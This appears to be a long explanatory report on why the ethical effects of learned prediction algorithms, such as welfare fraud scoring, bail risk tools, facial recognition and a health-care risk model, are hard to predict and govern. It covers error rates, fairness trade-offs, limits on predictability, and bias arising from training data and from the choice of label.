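# Why the ethical impacts of learned algorithms are hard to predict and govern

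## Learned algorithms and the ethical questions they raise

A learned algorithm is a procedure whose rules come from data instead of from a programmer. Banks use such procedures to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to identify patients who need extra care, courts to judge who may reoffend, and city governments to choose which benefit claims to check more closely. The results can change a person's life, and the people responsible often discover a system's effects on others only after it is in use. In this report, the developer is the organisation that builds a system, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make decisions. Sometimes one organisation does both.

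### How a model is made and used

Suppose a city wants to find the benefit applications that most need investigating, and it has files on past applications. Each file contains information about the case, called features, such as the number of missing documents or a recent change of address. Each file also contains a recorded outcome, called the label, which here is whether an official judged that the application needed investigating.

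Training is a search for a formula that connects an application's features to its label. The computer starts with a formula full of adjustable numbers, uses it to score every past application, and measures how far the scores are from the labels, counting a label as 1 for "needed investigating" and 0 otherwise. It then adjusts the numbers to shrink the gap, usually many times, and the resulting formula is the model. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives a simple measure of the gap: the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all past cases, where xᵢ stands for the features of case i, yᵢ for its label and r(xᵢ) for its score.

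Ideally, the score would equal the true share of applications that need investigating among those with exactly the same features. No city has enough files to calculate that share directly for every combination of features. Fifteen yes-or-no features already allow 32,768 combinations, and many of them will appear rarely or never in the records. The model therefore estimates the share by extending patterns from other cases, and it is always somewhat uncertain whether those patterns hold for the new case.

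To turn scores into decisions, the city also has to pick a threshold, the score above which it flags a case. That choice depends on how bad it thinks each kind of mistake is. Suppose a wrongful investigation does harm W, a missed case does harm M, and the score r is a true probability. Flagging someone then has an expected harm of (1 − r) × W, and leaving them alone has an expected harm of r × M, so flagging does less harm when r is greater than W/(W + M). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful investigation is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.75.

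Amsterdam built a real system of this kind, which the city lists in the Dutch government's algorithm register as Smart Check. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the model used 15 features and sent every application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. Flagged applications were not automatically rejected, but the investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.56 implies that a wrongful investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a miss. This holds only if the scores are true probabilities, and Lighthouse Reports judged them poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match the real frequencies.

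### Counting the errors

The invented city now runs its model on 1,000 new applications and has experts check all of them. Statisticians show the results in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs investigation | 70 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Does not need it | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
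| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of applications that truly need investigation, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The other figures all start from the same 90 wrongly flagged people and divide by different totals:

- The false positive rate is 90 out of the 900 applications with nothing to investigate, or 10%. It is the risk that an applicant with nothing wrong runs of getting a flag anyway.
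- The false discovery rate is 90 out of the 160 flagged applications, or about 56%. An investigator who opens a flagged file will find no good reason for the flag more often than not.
- The false positive share is 90 out of all 1,000 applications, or 9%. It measures how much wrongful investigation a whole group has to put up with.

This model is 88% accurate, since it gets 880 of 1,000 cases right. But a model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate, even though it would be useless for finding the people it was meant to flag. *Classification* gives a similar example of a predictor that always answers that a given person will have no fatal traffic accident next year, which would almost always be right but would not identify anyone at risk.

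Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose the city raises it and the model flags 80 applications, 50 rightly and 30 wrongly. The false positive rate drops to 3.3% and the false discovery rate to 37.5%, but the model misses half of the cases that needed investigation.

The base rate matters just as much, and it lies outside the model. If the original system were used in a town where only 20 applications in 1,000 need investigation, and it still caught 70% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would flag 14 applications rightly and 98 wrongly. Its false discovery rate would be 87.5%, although its false positive rate would be unchanged. If the two places were two groups within one city, the model would look fair when judged by false positive rates but unfair when judged by false discovery rates. This is the root of the conflicts between measures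 of fairness.

These calculations depend on someone's judgement of which applications needed investigating, and Amsterdam admitted that its own labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The standard mathematics also assumes, as *Classification* points out, that a prediction cannot influence the outcome it predicts. Deployers constantly break this assumption. A school, for example, predicts which students will drop out so that it can help them, and if the help works, the prediction turns out wrong.

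### Reading a rule and testing a model

Before learned algorithms, an official might have written a rule to investigate any application with two or more missing documents and undeclared savings. A lawyer or a claimant could read that rule before anyone applied it and work out exactly which applications it would flag.

A readable rule can still be a bad one. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities scored benefit recipients with the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet with a short script. In Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, journalists reconstructed its calculations and described the scoring as random and prejudiced. But once they had the spreadsheet, they could follow the calculations and dispute them.

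Some fitted models are nearly as easy to follow. In a linear model, each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, so a change of address might add 0.1 for everyone. In a non-linear model, the effect of one feature can depend on the others. For example, a change of address might raise the score of a young man living alone and lower that of a mother of three. With hundreds of features, there are too many of these dependencies for anyone to list, which is one reason these models surprise the people who build them.

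Rotterdam's welfare model took 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills. If every input were a yes or no, the number of possible combinations would have 95 digits, far too many for anyone to check one by one. Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model and studied it by experiment, much as a biologist studies an organism that nobody designed.

Amsterdam tried a compromise by choosing an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of fitted model designed so that people can follow how it reaches a score. This helps people understand why a particular application was flagged. But they cannot tell from the formula alone how often the system will wrongly flag women or parents, for example, because that also depends on who applies. The city had to run the model on real applications to find out.

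### A map of the concerns

Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues (2016), in *The ethics of algorithms*, sorted the ethical problems into six kinds, based on what an algorithm does. It turns data into evidence, and the evidence prompts an action. Because this process is partly automatic, it is harder to say who is responsible for the result. Three of the concerns are about the evidence, two are about the effects of acting on it, and the last, traceability, involves both.

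The evidence may be inconclusive, because a model finds correlations rather than causes and its output is a probability. In the invented city, more than half of the flagged applicants had nothing to investigate, so a flag is weak grounds for treating any one of them as a suspect. The evidence may also be inscrutable. If neither the applicant nor the caseworker can see how the features produced the score, neither can challenge it properly. Finally, the evidence may be misguided, because a conclusion is no more reliable than the data behind it. If past investigators looked harder at one neighbourhood, the labels will reflect that, and so will a model trained on them.

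Outcomes can be unfair even when the evidence is good. A fairly accurate model could still direct most home visits to single parents. Transformative effects are changes in how people and institutions behave once an algorithm mediates between them. These changes are slower and harder to attribute to any single decision, and the literature treats them mainly as threats to autonomy and privacy. For example, applicants may begin to arrange their lives around what they think will trigger a flag. Traceability is the difficulty of linking a harm to its cause and to someone responsible when one firm supplied the data, another built the model and a caseworker relied on its output.

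One wrongful home visit can involve four or five of these at once, so the map is more useful as a list of things to ask about than for diagnosing what went wrong.

Five years later, much of the same Oxford group updated the map in *The Ethics of Algorithms* (Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021). They searched for work published between November 2016 and March 2020, found 4,891 distinct papers and reviewed 118 of them in full. They kept all six headings but changed the content, mainly by adding proposed remedies for each problem: standard data sheets to document where a dataset came from, audits, participation by the people affected, and bodies for ethical oversight.

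They also devoted much more space to the sociotechnical view, which considers the model together with the people, rules and institutions around it. They drew on Selbst and co-authors, who had described five traps for designers. A designer may model only part of the system in which fairness matters, reuse a tool in a setting it does not suit, assume a formula can fully capture fairness, overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, or forget that the best solution may involve no technology.

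Two further ideas, group privacy and "agency laundering", refine the original map. Group privacy is at stake because a system can infer facts about someone from other people who resemble them, so a person who withholds their own data may still be profiled. Agency laundering is Rubel, Castro and Pham's term for distancing oneself from a morally suspect act by blaming the algorithm. Their example is Facebook, whose advertising system offered antisemitic audience categories to reporters from the news organisation ProPublica. The company replied that algorithms had created the categories from what users typed, and that it had never intended such a use. To counter this sort of evasion, Tsamados and colleagues cite a proposal by Luciano Floridi, a co-author of both papers, to hold everyone who causally contributed to a harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. The proposal aims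 to correct the system rather than punish people.

The 2021 review acknowledges that the six categories leave out the use of algorithms for socially good ends, but otherwise concludes that they have held up. The review comes from the same group that proposed the categories, so its assessment is not independent, but the amount of new research that fitted under each category is some evidence for its conclusion.

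### The dilemma of control

An official who has the map knows what to ask, but some of the answers will come late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, people can still control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

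Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Decades later the problems were clear, but other technologies had developed around the car, so any change to it required many others.

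Collingridge thought this problem could be addressed. He had little faith in better forecasting and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. His own answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. An engineer in 1990 could foresee the effects of electric cars far better than one in 1908 could foresee those of the first cars.

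Later experience mostly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, finds that the tension is real but less disabling than its strongest versions imply. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, but struggled when the risk depended heavily on how people and institutions responded, or when the technology was diffuse and ill-defined.

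Learned algorithms seem to fall on both sides of that line. Skewed labels are a well-known source of harm, and a developer can look for them in advance. It is much harder to predict how caseworkers will treat a flag. A model's threshold is easy to change because it is one number. The contracts, staffing and habits of the organisation around the model are more likely to become difficult to change over time. The *fraudescorekaart* was only a spreadsheet, but it lasted twenty years. Amsterdam tried Smart Check on live applications for three months in 2023, disliked the results and shelved it that November.

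Recent writers worry that AI leaves less time for this kind of correction. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that where harms spread quickly from one system to another, action delayed to gather more information may come too late to work. But *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions, which people can change.

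Governing a learned algorithm therefore means looking for problems at every stage, while changes are still easy to make. The work starts with deciding whether to use a prediction at all, then moves to checking the data, testing the model, choosing a measure of fairness, looking for harms that arise in use, and assessing impacts in advance. Outside audits, trials and monitoring follow, and then appeals, human review and liability for the harms that nobody caught.

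## Deciding whether to use a prediction at all

A city that cannot check every benefit application has to choose which ones to check. Its caseworkers could pick the applications that look suspicious to them, the council could write a rule, or the city could choose at random. The city could also use a learned algorithm, and that option is easiest to reject before anyone has built the algorithm.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a class of these systems should count as illegitimate until the people behind them show otherwise. Predictive optimization is their name for systems that meet three conditions: machine learning produces the rule, the rule predicts a future event, and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that individual. For example, a college meets all three if it uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year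 grades and admits those with the best predictions. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't qualify, because a person wrote the rule. Training a model on admissions officers' past decisions doesn't qualify either, because the model imitates their judgement instead of predicting a future event. The invented city's welfare model falls just outside the definition because its label was an official's judgement, though several of the objections still apply to it.

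### Seven objections

Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail. The eight included COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate the risk a defendant poses, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate for child mistreatment. Developers of the eight systems commonly promised accuracy, fairness and savings in staff time. Wang and colleagues describe seven recurring flaws that undermine those promises.

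The most basic flaw in relying on predictions is that a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly identify a student as likely to drop out, but extra tutoring won't help if the student is leaving because of a move to another city. Sometimes the decision itself changes the outcome, as when high bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. A deployer therefore has to ask what it will do about a high score, and whether that helps the people who get one. Researchers found that reminding defendants of their court date reduced the number who failed to appear, and a court can send reminders without scoring anyone.

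A model can also predict the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes, which is a problem with the choice of labels. Or it can be used on a population that differs from the one it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. The Public Safety Assessment, another pre-trial tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. But in some places that used it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in its training data, so courts there detained too many people. Deployers therefore need to know where the training cases came from and who is missing from them. The lender Upstart, for example, has default data only for people who received a loan.

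Predictive tools are often less accurate in use than their developers' figures suggest. In 2017 the health software company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a random patient who develops the condition gets a higher score than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63. Epic later stopped selling a single version for all hospitals.

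People also adapt to being scored. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and they can easily guess that disagreeing is safer. A proposed score for allocating donor kidneys would have favoured patients expected to live longest after a transplant. The proposal failed partly because it would have given people with failing kidneys a reason to neglect them, since patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant.

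The other two flaws concern fairness and staff time. When groups have different base rates, no adjustment to the model can equalise every kind of error between them, and the best remedy may be outside the model, such as a college's outreach to schools. People also need to be able to challenge mistakes, which requires an explanation, access to their data and someone to review the decision. Providing these takes staff time that the system was supposed to save.

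The paper turns the seven flaws into a list of 27 questions, two to five for each, and argues that a project should stop if its developers cannot answer them satisfactorily. It calls for stronger answers when the stakes are high, when the system imposes a burden such as detention, and when people cannot go elsewhere, so a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday has little to justify. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) offers a similar set of questions, drawn from the long debate in the social sciences about whether a test measures what it should.

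The paper gives concrete evidence of six of the seven flaws in COMPAS, but its evidence for all seven in Velogica, a life insurance tool, is partial or circumstantial. It covers eight systems chosen because they were consequential and well documented, so the results cannot show how common the flaws are in general. Most of the evidence compares a system with its developer's promises, but a system can fall short of those promises and still make better decisions than the people or rules it replaced.

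### Why life outcomes are hard to predict

The objection about accuracy has the most systematic evidence. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a contest the team ran, the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used data from a study that followed children born in large US cities around 2000, with surveys at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Researchers interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, visited the children's homes and tested their vocabulary.

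The contest took place after the study had collected its age-15 data but before outsiders could see them. The organisers picked six outcomes: the child's school grades and "grit", eviction, material hardship, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Teams received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, plus the six outcomes for half of the families. They had to predict the outcomes for the other half. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many of them used machine learning.

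The organisers scored each entry with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the team's prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect entry scores 1, and an entry that predicts the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only about 11% smaller than if the team had guessed the average every time. At 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

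The organisers also built a simple benchmark, a regression with only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an age-9 measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many were worse. The choice of method made little difference, since even the two most divergent entries were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth. For eviction, layoffs and job training, the errors were large for families who experienced the event and small for everyone else. That is discouraging for a social service that wants to find the families about to lose their homes.

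In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions of grades had failed. They deliberately included many children who had done much better or worse than the winning model predicted. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

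They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is a child's outcome, X is the child's recorded features, and f̂(X) is the model's prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among children with identical recorded features. The second is learning error, the difference between the model's prediction and the true average for those children, and it is the only term a better algorithm can reduce.

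The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. One boy, Charles, normally did his online schooling in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. During the term used to measure his grades, he worked in the basement and played video games. His grade average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the prediction was 3.15. Nobody could have recorded this change when he was 9. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was small, which the survey had not asked about. Hennessey had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, and it did not show that their relationship included physical fights and calls to the police.

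More data does not necessarily solve the problem. Extra cases help only with learning error, while extra features can reduce irreducible error but also give the model more to learn from the same number of cases. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 features to 1,000 and allowed only interactions between pairs, the model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from the 2,121 children in the Challenge whose grades were known.

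All the Challenge entries date from 2017, and current AI systems might well reduce the learning error. Neither study measured how much of the error was irreducible, so it is unclear how much that would help. The results also come from one survey and six outcomes. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the time horizon is very short or when a person's past outcome is a good guide to the next one. They think such cases are the exception in policy, but some decisions come closer to them than forecasting a teenager's grades six years ahead does.

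### The case for prediction

None of this shows that people predict any better. A judge deciding on bail also has to guess what a defendant will do, and an official writing a rule guesses about thousands of people at once. Johnson and Zhang, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, point out that governments seldom test whether such rules achieve their goals, and that interest groups can get their own members added to the list of those who qualify.

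Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argued that many decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain but not what causes rain, because the umbrella will not affect the weather. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which is a painful waste for patients who die within the year. They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

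Wang and colleagues think those figures count against the idea. For every futile operation avoided, nearly four patients would lose one that was not futile, a false discovery rate of 79%. Wang and colleagues also note that the model predicts who will die, and not who would benefit most from surgery. Both points are fair, but the operations would go to other patients who are more likely to live long enough to benefit, so the high error rate alone doesn't show whether the policy does more good than harm.

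*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provided stronger evidence from bail decisions, using data on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

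The researchers simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to jail. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear, which the paper counts as crime, would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. It could have done either while also reducing racial disparities.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, so the simulation assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same features. This could be wrong if judges had noticed something in the courtroom that was missing from the file. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others, so the researchers could run a second test without this assumption. They took the people whom lenient judges had released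 and had the model jail the riskiest of them until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. Everyone the model left free had actually been released, so their behaviour was on record. The model again did better than the stricter judges.

Other comparisons suggest that whether algorithms predict better than people depends on the conditions. Dressel and Farid found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, and Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence of the limits to prediction. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. They then tried three other datasets, and the algorithms were more accurate than people on all of them. The gap was especially large when participants did not immediately learn whether each guess was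 right, which is closer to a judge's situation.

But the bail study was a simulation, and in a real courtroom a judge can overrule the model. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. A court that buys a good model may therefore see much less improvement than the simulation predicted. Dressel and Farid found that a formula with two features performed almost as well as COMPAS with 137. Like the four-variable benchmark in the Challenge, this suggests that a deployer who wants a prediction may not need a complicated model.

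### Whether an algorithm is easier to correct than a person

Supporters of prediction also have an argument that does not depend on accuracy. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that discrimination can be easier to detect when a model is involved. Suppose a company rejects a woman for a job and she suspects that her sex was the reason. The manager can offer a plausible explanation, and may sincerely believe it, but cannot go back and judge the same application with a man's name on it. If the company used a model, an investigator can run that test. The investigator can also see which outcome the company told the model to predict, which features it supplied and which past employees it used as examples. A court can examine each of these human choices.

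A model is also easier to correct than people are. A company that finds a bias in its model can change the label or the features, and every later decision will use the new version. Changing the habits of a hundred managers takes much longer, and it is hard to tell whether it has worked.

The argument depends on the law requiring companies to keep these records and let investigators see them. In practice, access has often been poor. Defendants cannot correct the information about them that COMPAS uses, and even experts struggle to understand its models. In Allegheny County, researchers discovered that a glitch had produced wrong risk scores for some families. They could find the error because the scores were on record, whereas a caseworker's hunch rarely is. But the families under investigation did not know about the error and had no way to challenge it.

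Wang and colleagues also doubt that a technical correction is enough. Adjusting a hiring model does nothing about the harassment that drives women out of a workplace. They also worry that a model locks in one definition of fairness and applies it everywhere, whereas human decision-makers might have kept arguing about it. These concerns are a good reason to do more than repair the model, but they don't make a biased manager any easier to inspect.

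### Comparing a system with what it replaces

Both sides can accept comparing the system with the process it would replace, using the same cases and outcomes. The bail study tried to do this. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model beats simple models and human experts in their own setting, and whether any gain is worth the cost. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would leave the same flaws in place or cause other serious harm. The two camps have moved closer together. All four critics and Salganik co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which has 35 authors.

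The invented city's model flagged 160 of 1,000 applications, 70 of them rightly and 90 wrongly. Suppose that caseworkers, choosing 160 files from the same 1,000, would have found 50 of the cases that needed investigation and wrongly chosen 110 others. The model is clearly better than the caseworkers on these counts. But suppose that a short written rule would have found 65 and wrongly flagged 95. The model's advantage over the rule is five cases, and the city has to decide whether these justify giving up a rule that any applicant can read.

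The comparison should also include lotteries. A college could draw at random among all applicants who meet a minimum standard, and so at least acknowledge how little anyone can predict. Written rules also have advantages that error counts don't measure. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities offered them by category, such as healthcare workers and older people. Healthcare workers got early access partly because they were at high risk and partly because they had earned it, a reason the public could understand and debate. A model that ranked people by their risk of death would not have taken that reason into account.

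A comparison with earlier decisions can show that the algorithm does worse. Wang and colleagues report that Cheng and co-authors found larger racial disparities in the Allegheny tool's recommendations than in those the county had made before introducing it. But the outcomes needed for such a comparison are often missing. The invented city had experts check all 1,000 applications, whereas a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The bank needs either a natural experiment, such as New York's random assignment of judges, or a trial of its own.

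There is still no agreement on what to do when nobody has made the comparison. Wang and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers and deployers. That seems right, because developers and deployers hold the records, and outsiders have so far had to prove harm one system at a time. But the existing process deserves the same scrutiny. The United States holds more than 400,000 people in jail before trial, and if the bail study is even roughly right, many of them are there because a judge misjudged the risk.

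## Checking the training data and what the model is taught to predict

If a city decides to try a prediction, it should examine its data before training a model. If the data include few people from some group, or officials recorded outcomes in a skewed way, the model will treat some people worse than others without anyone intending it. Collecting more data solves some of these problems but not others, and it can make things worse.

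### Groups with too few cases

Suppose that, among applicants who recently changed address, 40% of ordinary applicants need investigation but only 10% of seasonal workers, who move often, do. The city's files contain 950 of these ordinary applicants and 50 of these seasonal workers, and no feature in the data distinguishes the two groups. The score with the smallest squared error is the average over all 1,000 cases, which is (380 + 5)/1,000, or 38.5%. That is close to the true rate for ordinary applicants but almost four times the true rate for seasonal workers.

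Adding more files on seasonal workers would not be enough. With equal numbers of files from both groups, the model would give everyone a score of 25%, which is wrong for both. The city also needs a feature, such as the type of work, that lets the model score the two groups differently. The number of files would then matter a great deal, because the score for seasonal workers would depend on only 50 cases, five of which needed investigation.

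A small group also makes the model's mistakes harder to see. If the true error rate is p and the city tests the model on n people, the measured rate will fall within this range about 95% of the time:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true error rate is 10%, a test on 6,000 members of a group will usually show a rate between about 9.2% and 10.8%, while a test on 60 members will usually show one between about 2% and 18%. If the city measures 10% for the large group and 17% for the small one, it cannot tell whether the model is worse for the small group or the difference is due to chance. More data of the same kind solves this problem, but slowly, since halving the width of the range takes four times as many people.

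The best-known example is a study of face analysis, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It examined two standard collections of test photographs and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A system could do well on those tests while failing badly on darker-skinned people. The researchers assembled a more balanced collection and used it to test three commercial systems that guess a person's gender. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Later experiments altered only the skin tone in photographs and found that this did not explain the gap, so a developer who only adds darker faces may miss the cause.

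Those systems are now old, but Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the gaps remain in the latest tests by the US standards agency. These tests cover a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the system that police use to search their database of custody photographs. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the false positive rate at a lower setting was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

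The Home Office replied that it had since bought an algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. That result is more reassuring if the test included many people from each group, because a small test can miss a large difference. Knowing about a gap also does not ensure that anyone closes it. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had pushed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

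### People missing from the records

Some people are missing from the files entirely. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe a model that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. It scored 3.9 million children every month, using 280 variables from seven official sources, and suggested an alert for those scoring in the top 5%. Their organisation, Eticas, audited the model in 2019 and 2020.

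The auditors found that the model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children had no national identification number, so the records probably contained too few of them and too little about their lives. This may be why the model rated them as safer. It was least able to identify these children, who perhaps had the greatest need.

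The developers also left out 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, when they trained and tested the model, but the system scored these children anyway. A deployer can catch this gap more easily, by comparing the people it plans to score with the people in the training data.

That comparison would not reveal the migrant children, because someone without a record is on neither list. Another ten years of data from the same registry would leave out the same children. The deployer needs a count from outside its own files, such as a household survey or figures from schools and charities. Outsiders cannot check the auditors' figures, because the institutions that commissioned the report received it in March 2020 and never published it.

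### When the label is the wrong thing to predict

The same audit found that the model's label did not match officials' description of its scores. Officials described the scores as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. The developers had tried five labels and picked this one because the model could predict it best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears about them. The model's AUC of 0.94 therefore measures how well it predicts what the agency does, rather than how well it predicts a child's risk.

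Labels often record what an institution did rather than what happened to a person. An arrest depends on where the police were, and a supervisor's rating depends on the supervisor. Amsterdam's labels similarly depended on who judged the file.

The most thoroughly documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records from a large teaching hospital. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using data from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the extra-care programme if their risk scores were above the 97th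 percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The developer had deliberately excluded race from the features. Yet among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

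The explanation was that the developer had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year, assuming that sicker people cost more. They do on average, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They point to obstacles to getting care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination by doctors and lower trust in them. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check against cost, its own label, would have found almost nothing wrong.

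The researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted, to see how much the label mattered. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows what each model captured in the 3% of patients it ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
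| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, and the models differ only modestly in how well they predict. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first and the last. Doctors, who had the final say on many enrolments, corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

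The developer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, while the features and training method stayed the same.

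This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, although it comes from a test on past data, not from patients who received care under the new version. With the new label, people with poor access to care may still look healthier than they are, because a chronic condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it.

### How to check a label

A larger dataset would not have helped the hospital, because training on more cases would only have made the model better at predicting cost. Ordinary checks might not have caught the problem either. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured label. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues more generally that nobody can detect a biased label from the recorded data alone. If one group has worse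 recorded outcomes, the cause could be a real difference in outcomes or a difference in how people recorded them.

The check therefore needs information from outside the training data. One option is to compare the label with another measure of the same thing, as the researchers did with blood tests. Another is to have experts re-examine a sample of cases without seeing the original judgement. At a minimum, the deployer should know where the labels came from. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* advises people who publish health data to document who chose the labels and how they were produced, and to identify any that depended on individual discretion.

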